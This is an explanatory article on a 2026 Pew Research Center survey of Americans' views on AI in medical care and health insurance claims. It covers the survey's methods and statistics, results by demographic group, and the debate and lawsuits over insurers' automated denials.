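# The 2026 Pew survey on AI in medical and health insurance decisions

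## What Pew asked and how the survey was done

In a national survey in June 2026, US adults were generally open to artificial intelligence (AI) doing healthcare tasks such as translating for patients or analyzing scans. But they largely wanted a person to review its work and make the final decision. They resisted AI most in decisions on health insurance claims, where 46% wanted AI to play no role and 5% would let it decide alone.

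Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) published these results in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling and research organization in Washington that takes no policy positions. Pew is a subsidiary of the Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. The interviews ran from June 22 to 28, 2026, and the report came out on October 29.

A short article on a local New York news site, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), appeared the same afternoon. It noted that Pew measured public attitudes, which don't show whether a particular medical AI system is accurate or safe. National coverage followed in early November. The headline of CBS News' November 5 article, *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, is gloomier than Pew's title, but the article opens with the tasks people would accept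 AI doing.

### From the doctor's visit to the appeal

A medical decision is a decision about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. For example, a doctor who suspects that a woman has torn cartilage in her knee might decide she needs an MRI scan to confirm it. Her health insurer makes a separate coverage decision, which is a decision to approve or deny payment, before or after care. The insurer checks whether her plan covers MRI scans at all and whether this one is medically necessary. To judge medical necessity, it usually compares the doctor's notes with written criteria, which might require a patient with knee pain to try six weeks of physical therapy first.

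MRI scans are expensive, so many plans require prior authorization, which is approval the doctor's office must get from the insurer before the patient receives care. The office sends in a request with the notes, and the insurer approves or refuses it. If the insurer approves, the woman has her scan, and the imaging center then sends the insurer a claim, which is a request for payment. The insurer then makes another coverage decision. It normally pays for what it approved, but it can still refuse, for instance because the center billed for a different scan or because her insurance had lapsed by then. Most routine care, such as the office visit, needs no prior authorization, so the insurer learns of it only when the claim arrives.

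A refusal at either point is a denial. Suppose the insurer denies the scan because the notes don't mention physical therapy. The doctor still thinks the woman needs the scan, and she can still get it if she pays the full price herself. Otherwise, she can go without, try the therapy or appeal. An appeal is a formal request to reverse a denial. It goes first to the insurer, where someone who did not make the original decision reviews the case (an internal appeal). If the insurer upholds its denial, patients in most plans can take the case to an independent reviewer outside the company (an external review). Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, mainly to people 65 and older, also use prior authorization and have their own sequence of appeals.

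Although the doctor formally decides on care and the insurer only on payment, a denial before care often determines whether the patient gets it, because many people cannot pay for a scan or an operation themselves.

AI is now used at most points along this path. Doctors use it to read X-rays and to take notes on their conversations with patients. Kikuchi (2026) mentions both uses in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, and Mukherjee (2026), in *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*, describes hospitals and doctors as adopting AI rapidly. Insurers use it to sort prior authorization requests and claims and to compare them with the insurers' criteria. Doctors' offices and patients have begun using it to draft requests and appeals.

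### The question about eight tasks

Pew gave its respondents eight healthcare tasks and asked, for each one, whether they were open to AI doing it. The tasks were:

- schedule a medical appointment
- take notes during a medical appointment
- order prescription refills from a pharmacy
- translate for a patient
- explain lab results
- analyze medical scans, such as X-rays or MRI images
- make a diagnosis
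- decide on a health insurance claim

The wording of six of these tasks comes from a companion question in the same survey, which Pew Research Center (2026) printed in a questionnaire in August. Pew asked one of two randomly formed groups of respondents whether a healthcare provider should tell patients when AI does each task. Pew left the entries for translation and insurance blank in that question's list, so the wording of those two above is a paraphrase. Note-taking is inferred to have been on the October list because it is on the August one. The inference is fairly safe, since including note-taking brings the count to eight.

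For each task, people could say they were open to AI doing it on its own, were open to AI doing it with a final human review, wanted AI to have no part in it, or were not sure. Pew counts people who gave either of the first two answers as "open" to AI in that task. For translation, 26% would let AI work alone and 52% wanted human review, so 78% were open. Someone who reads only the combined figure could easily mistake it for approval of AI acting without a person checking its output first.

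The term "human review" is also broad. Here it means that a person checks the AI's output and makes the final decision. Pew's answer options do not specify who that person is, how long the check takes or whether the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. Respondents who pictured a radiologist studying every scan could therefore have chosen the same answer as those who pictured a busy employee clicking "approve".

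The insurance item is even less specific. Yam and colleagues describe it as being about decisions on claims. Strictly, a claim is a request for payment and prior authorization is an approval before care, but many people who have had a scan refused in advance would call that a denied claim. The item therefore cannot separate opinions about the two. The answers also did not distinguish approvals from denials, so a person who would let AI approve payment but never refuse it had no answer that clearly fit.

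Pew asked people whether they would be comfortable, uncomfortable or not sure if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. The summary of this question in Pasquini (2026), in *Appendix*, does not mention human review. Someone can accept AI in diagnosis when a doctor checks it and still be uneasy about its use, so the results of the two questions may differ. Pew also asked whether AI would lead to better or worse health for patients, a question it had asked in 2022, so the answers can be compared over time.

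In the questions it published in August, Pew shuffled the items in each list and reversed many of the answer scales for some respondents. These are standard precautions to keep any item or answer from gaining by always coming first. Where it offered "not sure" as an answer, Pew Research Center (2026) counted those replies separately from skipped questions. Many people have not made up their minds about medical AI. Without a "not sure" option, some of them would have guessed, and the results would have shown those guesses as opinions.

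### The American Trends Panel

All respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing survey panel of randomly recruited US adults, which people cannot sign up for on their own. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew has recruited members by mail since 2018. It draws a random sample of households from the Postal Service's list of delivery addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mails each household a letter with a small incentive. It asks for the adult with the next birthday so that the person most eager to take surveys can't simply volunteer. Pew recruited earlier members through random calls to landlines and cellphones.

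For the June survey, Pew selected 4,069 panel members, and 3,488 of them (86%) responded. Of the rest, 413 never logged on or came to the phone, 118 did but answered no questions, and 48 stopped partway. Pew removed the other two because their answers failed its quality checks, which look for patterns such as always choosing the first option. SSRS, the survey company that did the fieldwork, collected 3,362 of the responses online and 126 by telephone, in English and Spanish. Respondents received between $5 and $20, with more going to people from hard-to-reach groups.

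Pew included every non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel in the sample, so they made up a larger share of the sample than of the population (an oversample). A proportional sample would have contained too few Asian adults for precise figures about them. The figures for Asian adults represent English speakers only.

An oversample would distort the national results if every answer counted equally, so Pew weights the data. Respondents from groups that are too large in the sample count as less than one person each, and those from groups that are too small count as more than one. Pew sets the weights so that the sample matches the adult population on age, gender, education, race, region, religion, party, volunteering, how often people use the internet, and whether and how they voted in 2024. It limits the most extreme weights so that a few respondents cannot move a result very far.

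### The margin of error

Pew gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the full sample, at the 95% confidence level, to allow for chance in who ends up in the sample. If Pew drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in every 100 would produce a figure within 1.8 points of what it would get by surveying the whole population. In this sample, 46% want no AI in insurance claims, so the share in the whole population is probably between 44% and 48%.

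For a simple random sample of *n* people, and a result near 50%, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

A simple random sample of 3,488 people would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Pew's margin is a little wider because weighting respondents unequally reduces precision, which makes the sample about as informative as a simple random sample of 3,000.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The margin is 2.7 percentage points for the 1,669 men in the sample and 2.6 for the 1,777 women. Because both estimates have sampling error, a gap between men and women needs to be nearly 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

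All of this concerns sampling error, the effect of chance on who was selected. It does not cover errors that arise because people misunderstood the question or never answered Pew's letters.

### The 3% response rate

The 86% response rate covers only people who were already on the panel. Pew also publishes a cumulative response rate of 3%, which starts from the original invitations. The table shows the same steps for 1,000 people.

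| Step | Share who continue | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agree to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Still active in June 2026 | 40% | 36 |
| Answer the June 2026 survey | 86% | 31 |

A figure of 3% sounds damning, but it does not show that the results are wrong. What matters is whether the people who answered differ from the people who did not, on the opinion that Pew was asking about. Before weighting, the error from missing people is

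error = (share missing) × (respondents' figure − missing people's figure)

The low response rate could make the survey much less accurate if the people who responded differ from those who did not. In the survey, 46% want no AI in insurance claims. If the 97% who did not respond feel the same way, nonresponse causes no error. If 50% of them want no AI, the true figure is almost 50% and the survey is off by 3.9 points, more than twice the margin of error. Interviewing more people of the same kind would not reduce this error. If 86% of the whole population had responded, the same difference in opinion would have caused an error of only about half a point.

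Weighting is the main way Pew corrects for differences between people who join its panel and people who don't. People who rarely go online are probably less likely to join a panel that works mostly online, and they may well be warier of AI. Pew weights for internet use, so the ones who did join count for more, which should remove much of the bias. But weighting works only for traits that Pew can compare with a reliable outside figure, and Pew's weighting variables don't include trust in institutions, health, or whether an insurer has ever denied someone payment. A person who distrusts large organizations might throw Pew's letter away and might also want AI kept out of insurance claims, in which case Pew's 46% would be too low. Very sick people, who deal the most with both doctors and insurers, may have little energy for surveys, and it is hard to guess how their absence affects the result.

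Large differences in the results are therefore more reliable than small ones. A bias of four or five points would still leave a wide gap between the 46% who want AI kept out of insurance claims and the 5% who would let it decide alone. But it could easily create or erase a three-point difference between two tasks, even where the margin of error suggests the difference is real.

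## What Americans answered

Most Americans are open to AI in routine healthcare work such as translating for patients and scheduling appointments. Fewer are open to it in diagnosis, and the fewest in decisions on insurance claims. The table shows the national shares that Yam and colleagues give in their text. A blank cell means the text has no national figure for that answer.

| Task | AI alone | AI with human review | No AI |
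|---|---|---|---|
| Translate for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Schedule a medical appointment | | largest group | |
| Take notes during an appointment | | | |
| Order prescription refills | | | |
| Explain lab results | | about half or more | |
| Analyze medical scans | | about half or more | |
| Make a diagnosis | | | |
| Decide on an insurance claim | 5% | about 37% (estimate) | 46% |

AI translation has the most support, but two out of three people open to it want a person to check the work. Checking matters because a mistranslated dose can hurt a patient. The remaining 10% were unsure or gave no answer.

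A solid majority is also open to AI scheduling appointments. For prescription refills, Yam and colleagues report that 86% of upper-income adults are open to AI, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Lower-income adults are the least open, so the national share should be above 59%.

About half or more of adults would let AI analyze scans or explain lab results if a person reviewed its work. CBS News reported this as "more than half", which is slightly stronger. Support is lower for diagnosis. Yam and colleagues describe people as about as reluctant to let AI act alone in diagnosis as in insurance claims.

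Yam and colleagues conclude that people's openness to AI depends on what is at stake. That fits most of the results but does not fully explain why insurance claims come last. More people would let AI help with a scan, where a missed tumor can kill a patient, than with an insurance claim, where the patient can appeal a mistaken denial. People may care about who runs the AI as well as what it does.

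### Whether Americans reject AI

Americans oppose letting AI decide insurance claims alone, which only 5% would allow, but they do not reject AI in healthcare as a whole. For example, just 12% want no AI in translation.

Just under half of Americans (46%) want no AI in insurance claims. The 4-point gap from 50% is more than twice the margin of error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it, although nonresponse could.

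Almost as many Americans are open to AI having some role in health insurance decisions as are opposed to it. Yam and colleagues report that 40% of White adults, 45% of Hispanic adults, 39% of Black adults and 65% of Asian adults are open to it. Weighting the four groups by their approximate size gives a national figure of about 42%. That includes the 5% who would let AI decide alone, so about 37% would accept it with human review. Roughly 12% were unsure or gave no answer.

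Americans are divided over whether AI should have any part in insurance claims, but almost all agree that it should not decide them by itself. Nearly half oppose insurers using AI even with human review, while roughly four in ten would accept it.

Press coverage blurred this difference. CBS News wrote that people "draw the line" at AI driving diagnoses, which suggests a firmer refusal than Pew found. Heath (2026) made a stronger statement in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, a brief on a healthcare trade news site, writing that respondents were not comfortable with AI diagnosing conditions or deciding claims "even with a human in the loop". For insurance claims, that describes the 46% who want no AI, but not respondents in general. For diagnosis, Heath may have mixed up two of Pew's questions. Most people said they would be uncomfortable with their own doctor using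 AI for things like diagnoses, but Pew's description of that question does not mention a human in the loop.

### Comfort with AI at one's own doctor

Sixty percent of adults would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. Thirty percent would be comfortable, and 10% are not sure.

Many of the same people must have given both this answer and a favorable one on the eight tasks, even though the two seem to conflict. If 78% are open to AI translating and 60% are uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, the two groups add up to 138%, so at least 38% of adults belong to both. A journalist could accurately describe those people as open to AI or as wary of it.

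There is a similar overlap for medical scans. About half of adults or more would accept AI analyzing scans with human review, so about one in ten or more must accept that and still be uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI. Some may have assumed the doctor would follow the AI's advice without checking it. Others may feel uneasy about something they would allow, as many people do about surgery.

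The 60% figure shows that doctors who use AI will have to reassure many of their patients, but it does not measure how many of those patients would refuse to let a doctor use it.

### Expected effects on care

Americans are almost evenly split on whether AI in diagnosis and treatment will make patients' health better (37%) or worse (36%), while 26% expect little difference.

The 37% and 36% are a statistical tie. The margin of error of 1.8 points applies to a single figure. The gap between two answers to the same question has a wider margin:

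margin = 1.96 × √[(p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²) / *n*]

Here p1 and p2 are the two shares, and *n* is the effective sample size after weighting. Pew's margin of 1.8 points implies an effective sample of about 2,960 people, because 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.018)² ≈ 2,960. For the question about health, the result is

margin = 1.96 × √[(0.37 + 0.36 − 0.01²) / 2,960] ≈ 0.031

The gap is 1 point and the margin of error is 3.1 points, so another random sample of the same size could easily have put "worse" ahead.

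The margin of error for the gap between two answers is wider than the margin for either answer alone because each respondent can choose only one. A sample with too many optimists will usually have too few pessimists, and both errors shift the gap in the same direction.

Opinion is less balanced on the other effects Pew asked about. The table combines the results on health with the figures from *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*. The last column shows the result of applying the same formula to each gap.

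| Effect of AI on | Better | Worse | Gap | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' health | 37% | 36% | 1 point | 3.1 points |
| Privacy of health information | 8% | 51% | 43 points | 2.3 points |
| Patient-doctor relationship | 10% | 47% | 37 points | 2.4 points |
| Access to care | 31% | 20% | 11 points | 2.5 points |
| Cost of care | 19% | 26% | 7 points | 2.4 points |

People are most pessimistic about privacy and about the relationship between patients and doctors. While 37% of adults expect AI to improve patients' health, only 10% expect it to improve their relationship with doctors, so at least 27% expect better health without a better relationship.

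Access to care is the only item in the table on which clearly more people expect AI to make things better than worse. On cost, somewhat more expect it to make things worse, even though saving money is a common argument for automation. The other 55% of adults chose neither answer.

On each of five measures of AI's effects, between 22% and 32% of respondents were unsure. The three answers to the question about patients' health add up to 99%, so that question seems to have had no "not sure" option. The near-even split on health may therefore include many weakly held opinions, which new experiences with AI could change.

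### Confidence in doctors, insurers, AI companies and government

Americans have more confidence in how doctors will handle AI in healthcare than in how insurance companies, AI companies or the government will. For doctors, 26% of adults have high confidence, 34% have some and 25% have little or none. At least half of adults have little or no confidence in each of the other three.

These results suggest one reason for the strong resistance to AI in insurance claims. A doctor who uses AI to read a scan shares the patient's aim of finding out what is wrong. But an insurer saves money when it denies payment, so a patient may suspect that it will use AI to deny more claims. Such a patient might oppose AI in claims even if it were very accurate.

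The survey cannot confirm this explanation, because the insurance question combines the use of AI to decide claims with the insurer using it. To separate the two, Pew could ask half of its respondents about an insurer using AI to decide claims and the other half about an independent medical board using the same AI. If many more people accepted the board's use of AI, distrust of insurers would account for much of the opposition. Pew could also ask how people feel about insurers' human staff deciding claims, because some of the 46% may dislike how insurers make these decisions with or without AI.

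The low confidence in insurers also limits how much human review can reassure people, because the person reviewing a claim would normally work for the insurer or for a company it pays. People who distrust the insurer may not trust its reviewer either, and may have chosen "no AI" for that reason.

### Age, income, sex, race and education

Pasquini gives the results on comfort with one's own doctor using AI for different groups:

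| Group | Uncomfortable | Comfortable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Men | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Women | 65% | 24% | 10% |
| Ages 18–29 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| Ages 30–49 | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| Ages 50–64 | 55% | 34% | 10% |
| Ages 65 and older | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| White | 59% | 31% | 9% |
| Hispanic | 64% | 24% | 11% |
| Black | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 54% | 39% | 7% |
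| College degree | 59% | 34% | 7% |
| Postgraduate degree | 53% | 41% | 6% |

In every group in the table, more than half are uncomfortable. The groups differ in how large that majority is.

Comfort with AI in health care differs most by income. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 43% of higher-income adults would be comfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Pasquini's chart title describes adults with higher incomes and more education as "slightly more comfortable", which understates the income gap, since the higher-income share is nearly twice as large.

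Expectations about health differ even more by income. Among upper-income adults, 55% expect AI to lead to better health for patients and 26% expect worse. Among lower-income adults, 25% expect better and 41% expect worse. The national tie therefore combines opposing views from upper- and lower-income adults.

Pew does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that people with higher incomes expect AI to add to their good access to doctors, while people with lower incomes expect it to replace a doctor. Well-paid office workers may also have come to trust AI because they use it more in their jobs. Education may account for part of the gap, since people with more education tend to earn more. Yam and colleagues found that adults with the most education and income were more open to AI in all eight tasks than those with the least. But they compare groups on one trait at a time, so their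 figures do not show how much each trait matters on its own.

The share of women who are uncomfortable is 11 points higher than the share of men, far more than the gap of nearly 4 points that chance could easily produce. Men are also among the groups that expect AI to do more good than harm to patients' health.

Asian adults are the racial or ethnic group most open to AI. Among them, 65% support some AI role in insurance claims, at least 20 points more than among White, Black or Hispanic adults. But 54% would be uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI.

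Hispanic adults are slightly more open than White adults to AI in insurance claims but less comfortable with their own doctor using it. Both gaps are only 5 points, and the sample of Hispanic adults is much smaller than the full sample, so either gap could be due to chance.

Adults under 30 are the most likely of any age group to be uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment (68%). They are also more likely to expect AI to worsen patients' health (45%) than to improve it (31%). Adults 65 and older are more optimistic, with 42% expecting better health, 26% expecting worse and 30% expecting little difference.

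### What changed since 2022

Pew asked about some of the same subjects in a December 2022 survey of 11,004 adults. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks earlier, so most people had little experience with the kind of AI they now use.

In 2022, 39% of Americans were comfortable with AI at the doctor's office and 60% were uncomfortable. In 2026, 30% were comfortable and 60% were uncomfortable. The two surveys asked different questions, which could explain the drop in comfort even if no one changed their mind.

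The first difference is in the answer options. The two answers in 2022 add up to 99%, so Pew apparently did not offer "not sure" that year, or almost nobody chose it. In 2026, 10% chose it. If those people had been required to choose a side, the comfortable share could have been anywhere from 30% to 40%, and the uncomfortable share from 60% to 70%. The results are therefore compatible with anything from no change to a 10-point rise in discomfort.

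The wording also seems to have changed. In 2022, according to the technology news site IT-Online, Pew asked how people would feel if their own provider "relied on" AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. The title of Pew's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) uses the same wording. Pasquini describes the 2026 question as being about a doctor who "used" AI. "Relied on" suggests that the doctor might follow AI blindly, so the newer wording probably made people a little more comfortable. If so, it could have hidden some real growth in discomfort. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* also used "relied on" for the 2026 results, which makes the two questions look more alike than they were.

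Comparisons between groups are safer if the changes to the question affected the groups in similar ways. The gap between men and women has hardly changed. In 2022, 66% of women and 54% of men were uncomfortable, Hagen reported in *Survey*. In 2026, the figures were 65% and 54%.

The age pattern, by contrast, has reversed. Healthcare Dive, the trade news site that published Heath's brief, reported that in the earlier survey younger people were among the most open to their providers using AI. In 2026 they were the least comfortable. Between 9% and 11% of every age group chose "not sure", so that option cannot explain the age difference in 2026.

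The question about patients' health allows a more direct comparison. Yam and colleagues treat it as the same question in both years, and its three answers total 98% in 2022 and 99% in 2026, so the "not sure" option did not affect the results.

| Expected effect on patients' health | December 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 38% | 37% |
| Worse | 33% | 36% |
| Not much difference | 27% | 26% |

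Yam and colleagues describe opinion as largely unchanged. That is reasonable, although the share expecting worse health rose by 3 points. The margin for a change between two separate surveys comes from combining their individual margins:

margin = √(1.7² + 1.0²) ≈ 2 points

The margin of error is 1.7 percentage points for a share of 36% in 2026, and an estimated 1.0 point for 2022, assuming weighting reduced precision to a similar degree. A change of 3 points is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but rounding could account for up to 1 point of it. The change is too small to be good evidence that the whole country has become more pessimistic.

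Among adults under 30, however, the share expecting worse health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. This change has a wider margin of error because the samples of young adults are much smaller than the full samples. But even if Pew had interviewed only 1,000 adults under 30 in 2022 and 300 in 2026, the margin would be about 7 points, less than half of the 16-point increase.

Adults who turned 18 in the three and a half years between the surveys make up a little under 30% of today's 18-to-29-year-olds. If 29% of the rest of the group still expected AI to worsen patients' health, as in 2022, more than 80% of the newcomers would have to expect the same for the total to reach 45%. That is hard to believe, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

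Young adults' pessimism may have little to do with medicine. Yam and colleagues cite other Pew research in which young adults were increasingly wary of AI in general and worried that it would take jobs. A young person with that worry might answer almost any question about AI pessimistically.

Over the same period, the share of adults 65 and older expecting better health for patients rose 8 points, from 34% to 42%. Younger and older adults therefore moved in opposite directions while the national figures barely changed. Adults under 30 are roughly a fifth of the adult population, so a 16-point rise in the share of them expecting worse health would add about 3 points to the national share, which is as much as it actually rose.

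The share expecting worse health also rose 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults. These increases overlap with the one among young adults, because the Hispanic and Black populations are younger on average than the White population. Pew's published figures do not show whether older Hispanic and Black adults also became more pessimistic.

### Being told about AI and having a say

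In August, Pew published more results from the June survey, on whether patients want to know when their providers use AI. Kikuchi reports that 72% of adults consider it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tells them about it. Another 16% consider it somewhat important, and 7% consider it not too or not at all important. In Pew's more detailed figures, 44% chose "extremely important".

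Support for disclosure is broad, ranging from 68% among adults under 30 to 76% among those 65 and older, and from 62% among Asian adults to 75% among White adults. Older people are also more comfortable with AI than young people are, so wanting disclosure does not necessarily mean opposing AI.

Pew also asked half of the sample, 1,737 people, whether a provider should tell them when AI does each of six tasks. The margin of error for this smaller group is roughly 2.5 points.

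| Task | Should tell patients | Need not tell them | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Analyze medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

Whether people want to know about AI, like their openness to it, depends on the task. Eight in ten want to know when it is used in tasks that directly affect their care. Just over half want to know even when it is used in scheduling, where a mistake would usually mean little more than a wasted trip. A hospital that told patients only about AI in diagnosis would be telling most people less than they want to know.

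The biggest differences by race are in the medical tasks. For diagnosis, 86% of White adults and 83% of Asian adults want to know whether AI is used, compared with 72% of Hispanic adults and 64% of Black adults. The figure for Black adults is lower partly because 15% were not sure. Another 18% said providers do not need to tell them.

Almost half of adults (46%) are not sure whether a provider has ever used AI in their care, while 16% say one has and 37% say one has not. Some of those who said no are probably mistaken, because patients can't easily notice software that analyzes a scan. Adults with a postgraduate degree are more than twice as likely to report AI use as those with a high school diploma or less (25% compared with 11%), but the two groups are almost equally likely to be unsure.

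People who know that a provider has used AI often don't know much about how it was used. Of the 607 respondents who said a provider had used it, 22% said they understand how extremely or very well, 44% somewhat well, and 32% not too well or not at all well. Most opinions in the survey therefore come from people with little direct knowledge of AI in their own care. These opinions affect whether people trust their doctors, but they may change as patients learn more.

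More than half of adults (53%) feel they have little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. Another 16% feel they have some say, 17% quite a bit or a great deal, and 14% are not sure. White adults are the most likely to feel they have little or no say, at 60%, compared with 40% to 43% in the other racial and ethnic groups.

When Pew asked whether people would like more say, 63% said yes and 21% said they were comfortable with how much they had. Only 53% feel they have little or no say, so at least one in ten adults want more say without feeling that they have little or none now.

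Pew did not specify what having more say would involve. A patient could want a chance to ask questions, a right to refuse AI in a particular task, or a guarantee that a doctor will review its work. These would place very different demands on a hospital. For example, a hospital can easily let a patient refuse an AI note-taker, because the doctor can type the notes, but letting each patient refuse software built into its scanners is much harder.

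The August questions were about doctors and other healthcare providers, so they do not show how many people want their insurer to tell them when it uses AI to decide a claim, or how much say people feel they have over that use of AI.

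## Should AI have any part in coverage decisions?

Patient advocates and many physicians want insurers to keep AI out of decisions to deny payment. Insurers and Medicare officials want to use it to approve requests faster and find wasteful care, and they say clinicians will still make the denials. In the Pew survey, 46% of adults said they want no AI in insurance claims. That position goes further than the critics' main argument, which is about denials and gives little reason to oppose automatic approvals.

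### The case for keeping AI out of denials

Insurers save money when they deny payment, so critics fear they will use software to deny more requests at almost no cost. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued Medicare in March 2026 for records of Medicare's own AI program. In announcing the lawsuit, EFF warned that using an algorithm to decide on treatment could cause unwarranted and even discriminatory delays and denials.

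Patients also can't see how an insurer applied its rules to them. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a Medicare patient named Magnuson, whose doctors requested approval for a steroid injection for back pain. Medicare refused three times, and Magnuson then learned that AI had made the decision. Medicare's rules for that program require a clinician to review every denial, but a patient has no easy way to find out whether one did.

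Appeals are supposed to catch mistakes, but critics point out that few people appeal. An appeal takes time, paperwork and usually a doctor's help, and a sick person may give up. If nobody contests a wrong denial, the insurer saves the money and may never learn of the mistake.

Many doctors already think insurers deny too much. In a survey covered in The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny*, a third of physicians said that insurers often or always deny their prior authorization requests. This figure reflects doctors' impressions. They may interpret "often" differently, and a refused request is easier to remember than a routine approval. The figure also doesn't show whether AI had a part in the denials.

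### The case for using AI

Supporters point out that doctors have financial incentives too. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly for each service, so a doctor earns more by providing more services. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) acknowledges this incentive but strongly criticizes Medicare's use of AI.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, cites an estimate in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending. It also cites a much smaller estimate, from a commission that advises Congress, that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Medicare as a whole costs about $1 trillion a year. The potential savings therefore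 depend heavily on what counts as waste.

Unnecessary treatment can hurt people as well as cost money. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* mentions pain, bleeding and infection from procedures that patients did not need. CMS also expects technology to make reviews faster, more accurate and more consistent. Software can give the same answer every time it receives the same notes, while a tired reviewer might not. But if the software contains a mistaken rule, it will apply that rule to everyone.

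The evidence CMS offers for AI itself is mostly about speed. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts tried an AI tool on requests for hip and knee procedures and reported that it could process 88% of them in real time. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work in prior authorization. In a study of back surgery, a machine learning model was highly accurate at predicting what a group of physicians would recommend for the same patients. None of these results shows whether patients got better or worse care.

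The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators, surveyed health insurers in 16 states and reported in 2025 that 92% used AI or machine learning, planned to use it or planned to explore it. It also found that 83% were working with outside firms to build AI into their operations. According to CMS, prior authorization is among the most common purposes for which such firms sell their products.

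### The insurers' 2025 pledge

In June 2025, major private insurers pledged to reduce and improve prior authorization. According to CMS, their goals include communicating more clearly about decisions and appeals, approving most requests in real time by 2027, and having medical professionals review all clinical denials.

Real-time approval is hardly possible without automation, because a person cannot read a patient's notes in a few seconds. The pledge therefore divides the work as supporters of AI recommend, with software approving clear cases and people deciding on denials.

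It is too early to judge the pledge by its 2027 goal, and early signs are mixed. UnitedHealthcare and other commercial insurers have recently scaled back prior authorization, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. But CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital system, told a trade magazine that denials rose 7% in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year compared with a year earlier, according to The Hertel Report. An insurer can require approval for fewer services and still deny more of the remaining requests. CommonSpirit's figure also covers only one hospital system and does not separate denials that involved AI from the rest.

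Since March 31, 2026, CMS has required many insurers to publish their approval and denial rates, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*. After another year or two of these reports, researchers should be able to compare an insurer's rates before and after it changes its process.

### Cigna's PxDx

The insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. For example, a blood test might match a diagnosis of anemia but not one of back pain. This kind of check can be a simple list of permitted pairs and doesn't need AI in the modern sense. Critics of AI still often cite PxDx because they object to automatic denials of any kind.

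Cigna members sued the company in July 2023. They allege that it used PxDx to reject hundreds of thousands of claims automatically, without examining each one as California law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna called the lawsuit baseless and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

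In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied the plaintiffs' benefits but let them rewrite those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet reported that Drozd also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to argue that PxDx had denied their treatment. To have standing, a person must have suffered a harm that the court can connect to the defendant's actions.

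The ruling on standing illustrates the critics' point about secrecy. A patient who receives a denial letter can't easily tell whether a program or a person rejected the claim, but may need to know in order to sue over the program.

The case was still open in late August 2026. One plaintiff had left, and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Both sides then asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna's use of PxDx is undisputed, but it is still undecided whether that use broke the law.

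### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates what care a patient will need after leaving the hospital, including how long the patient is likely to stay in a nursing facility. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought, uses it for patients in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover from events such as a stroke or a broken hip.

The estate of Gene Lokken, a former member of a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. UnitedHealth says the program does not make coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, described it as a guide that helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI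 coverage denial case*.

The lawsuit is now narrower than the public argument about it. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrides several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but he let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who decides, but not that nH Predict's estimates were wrong.

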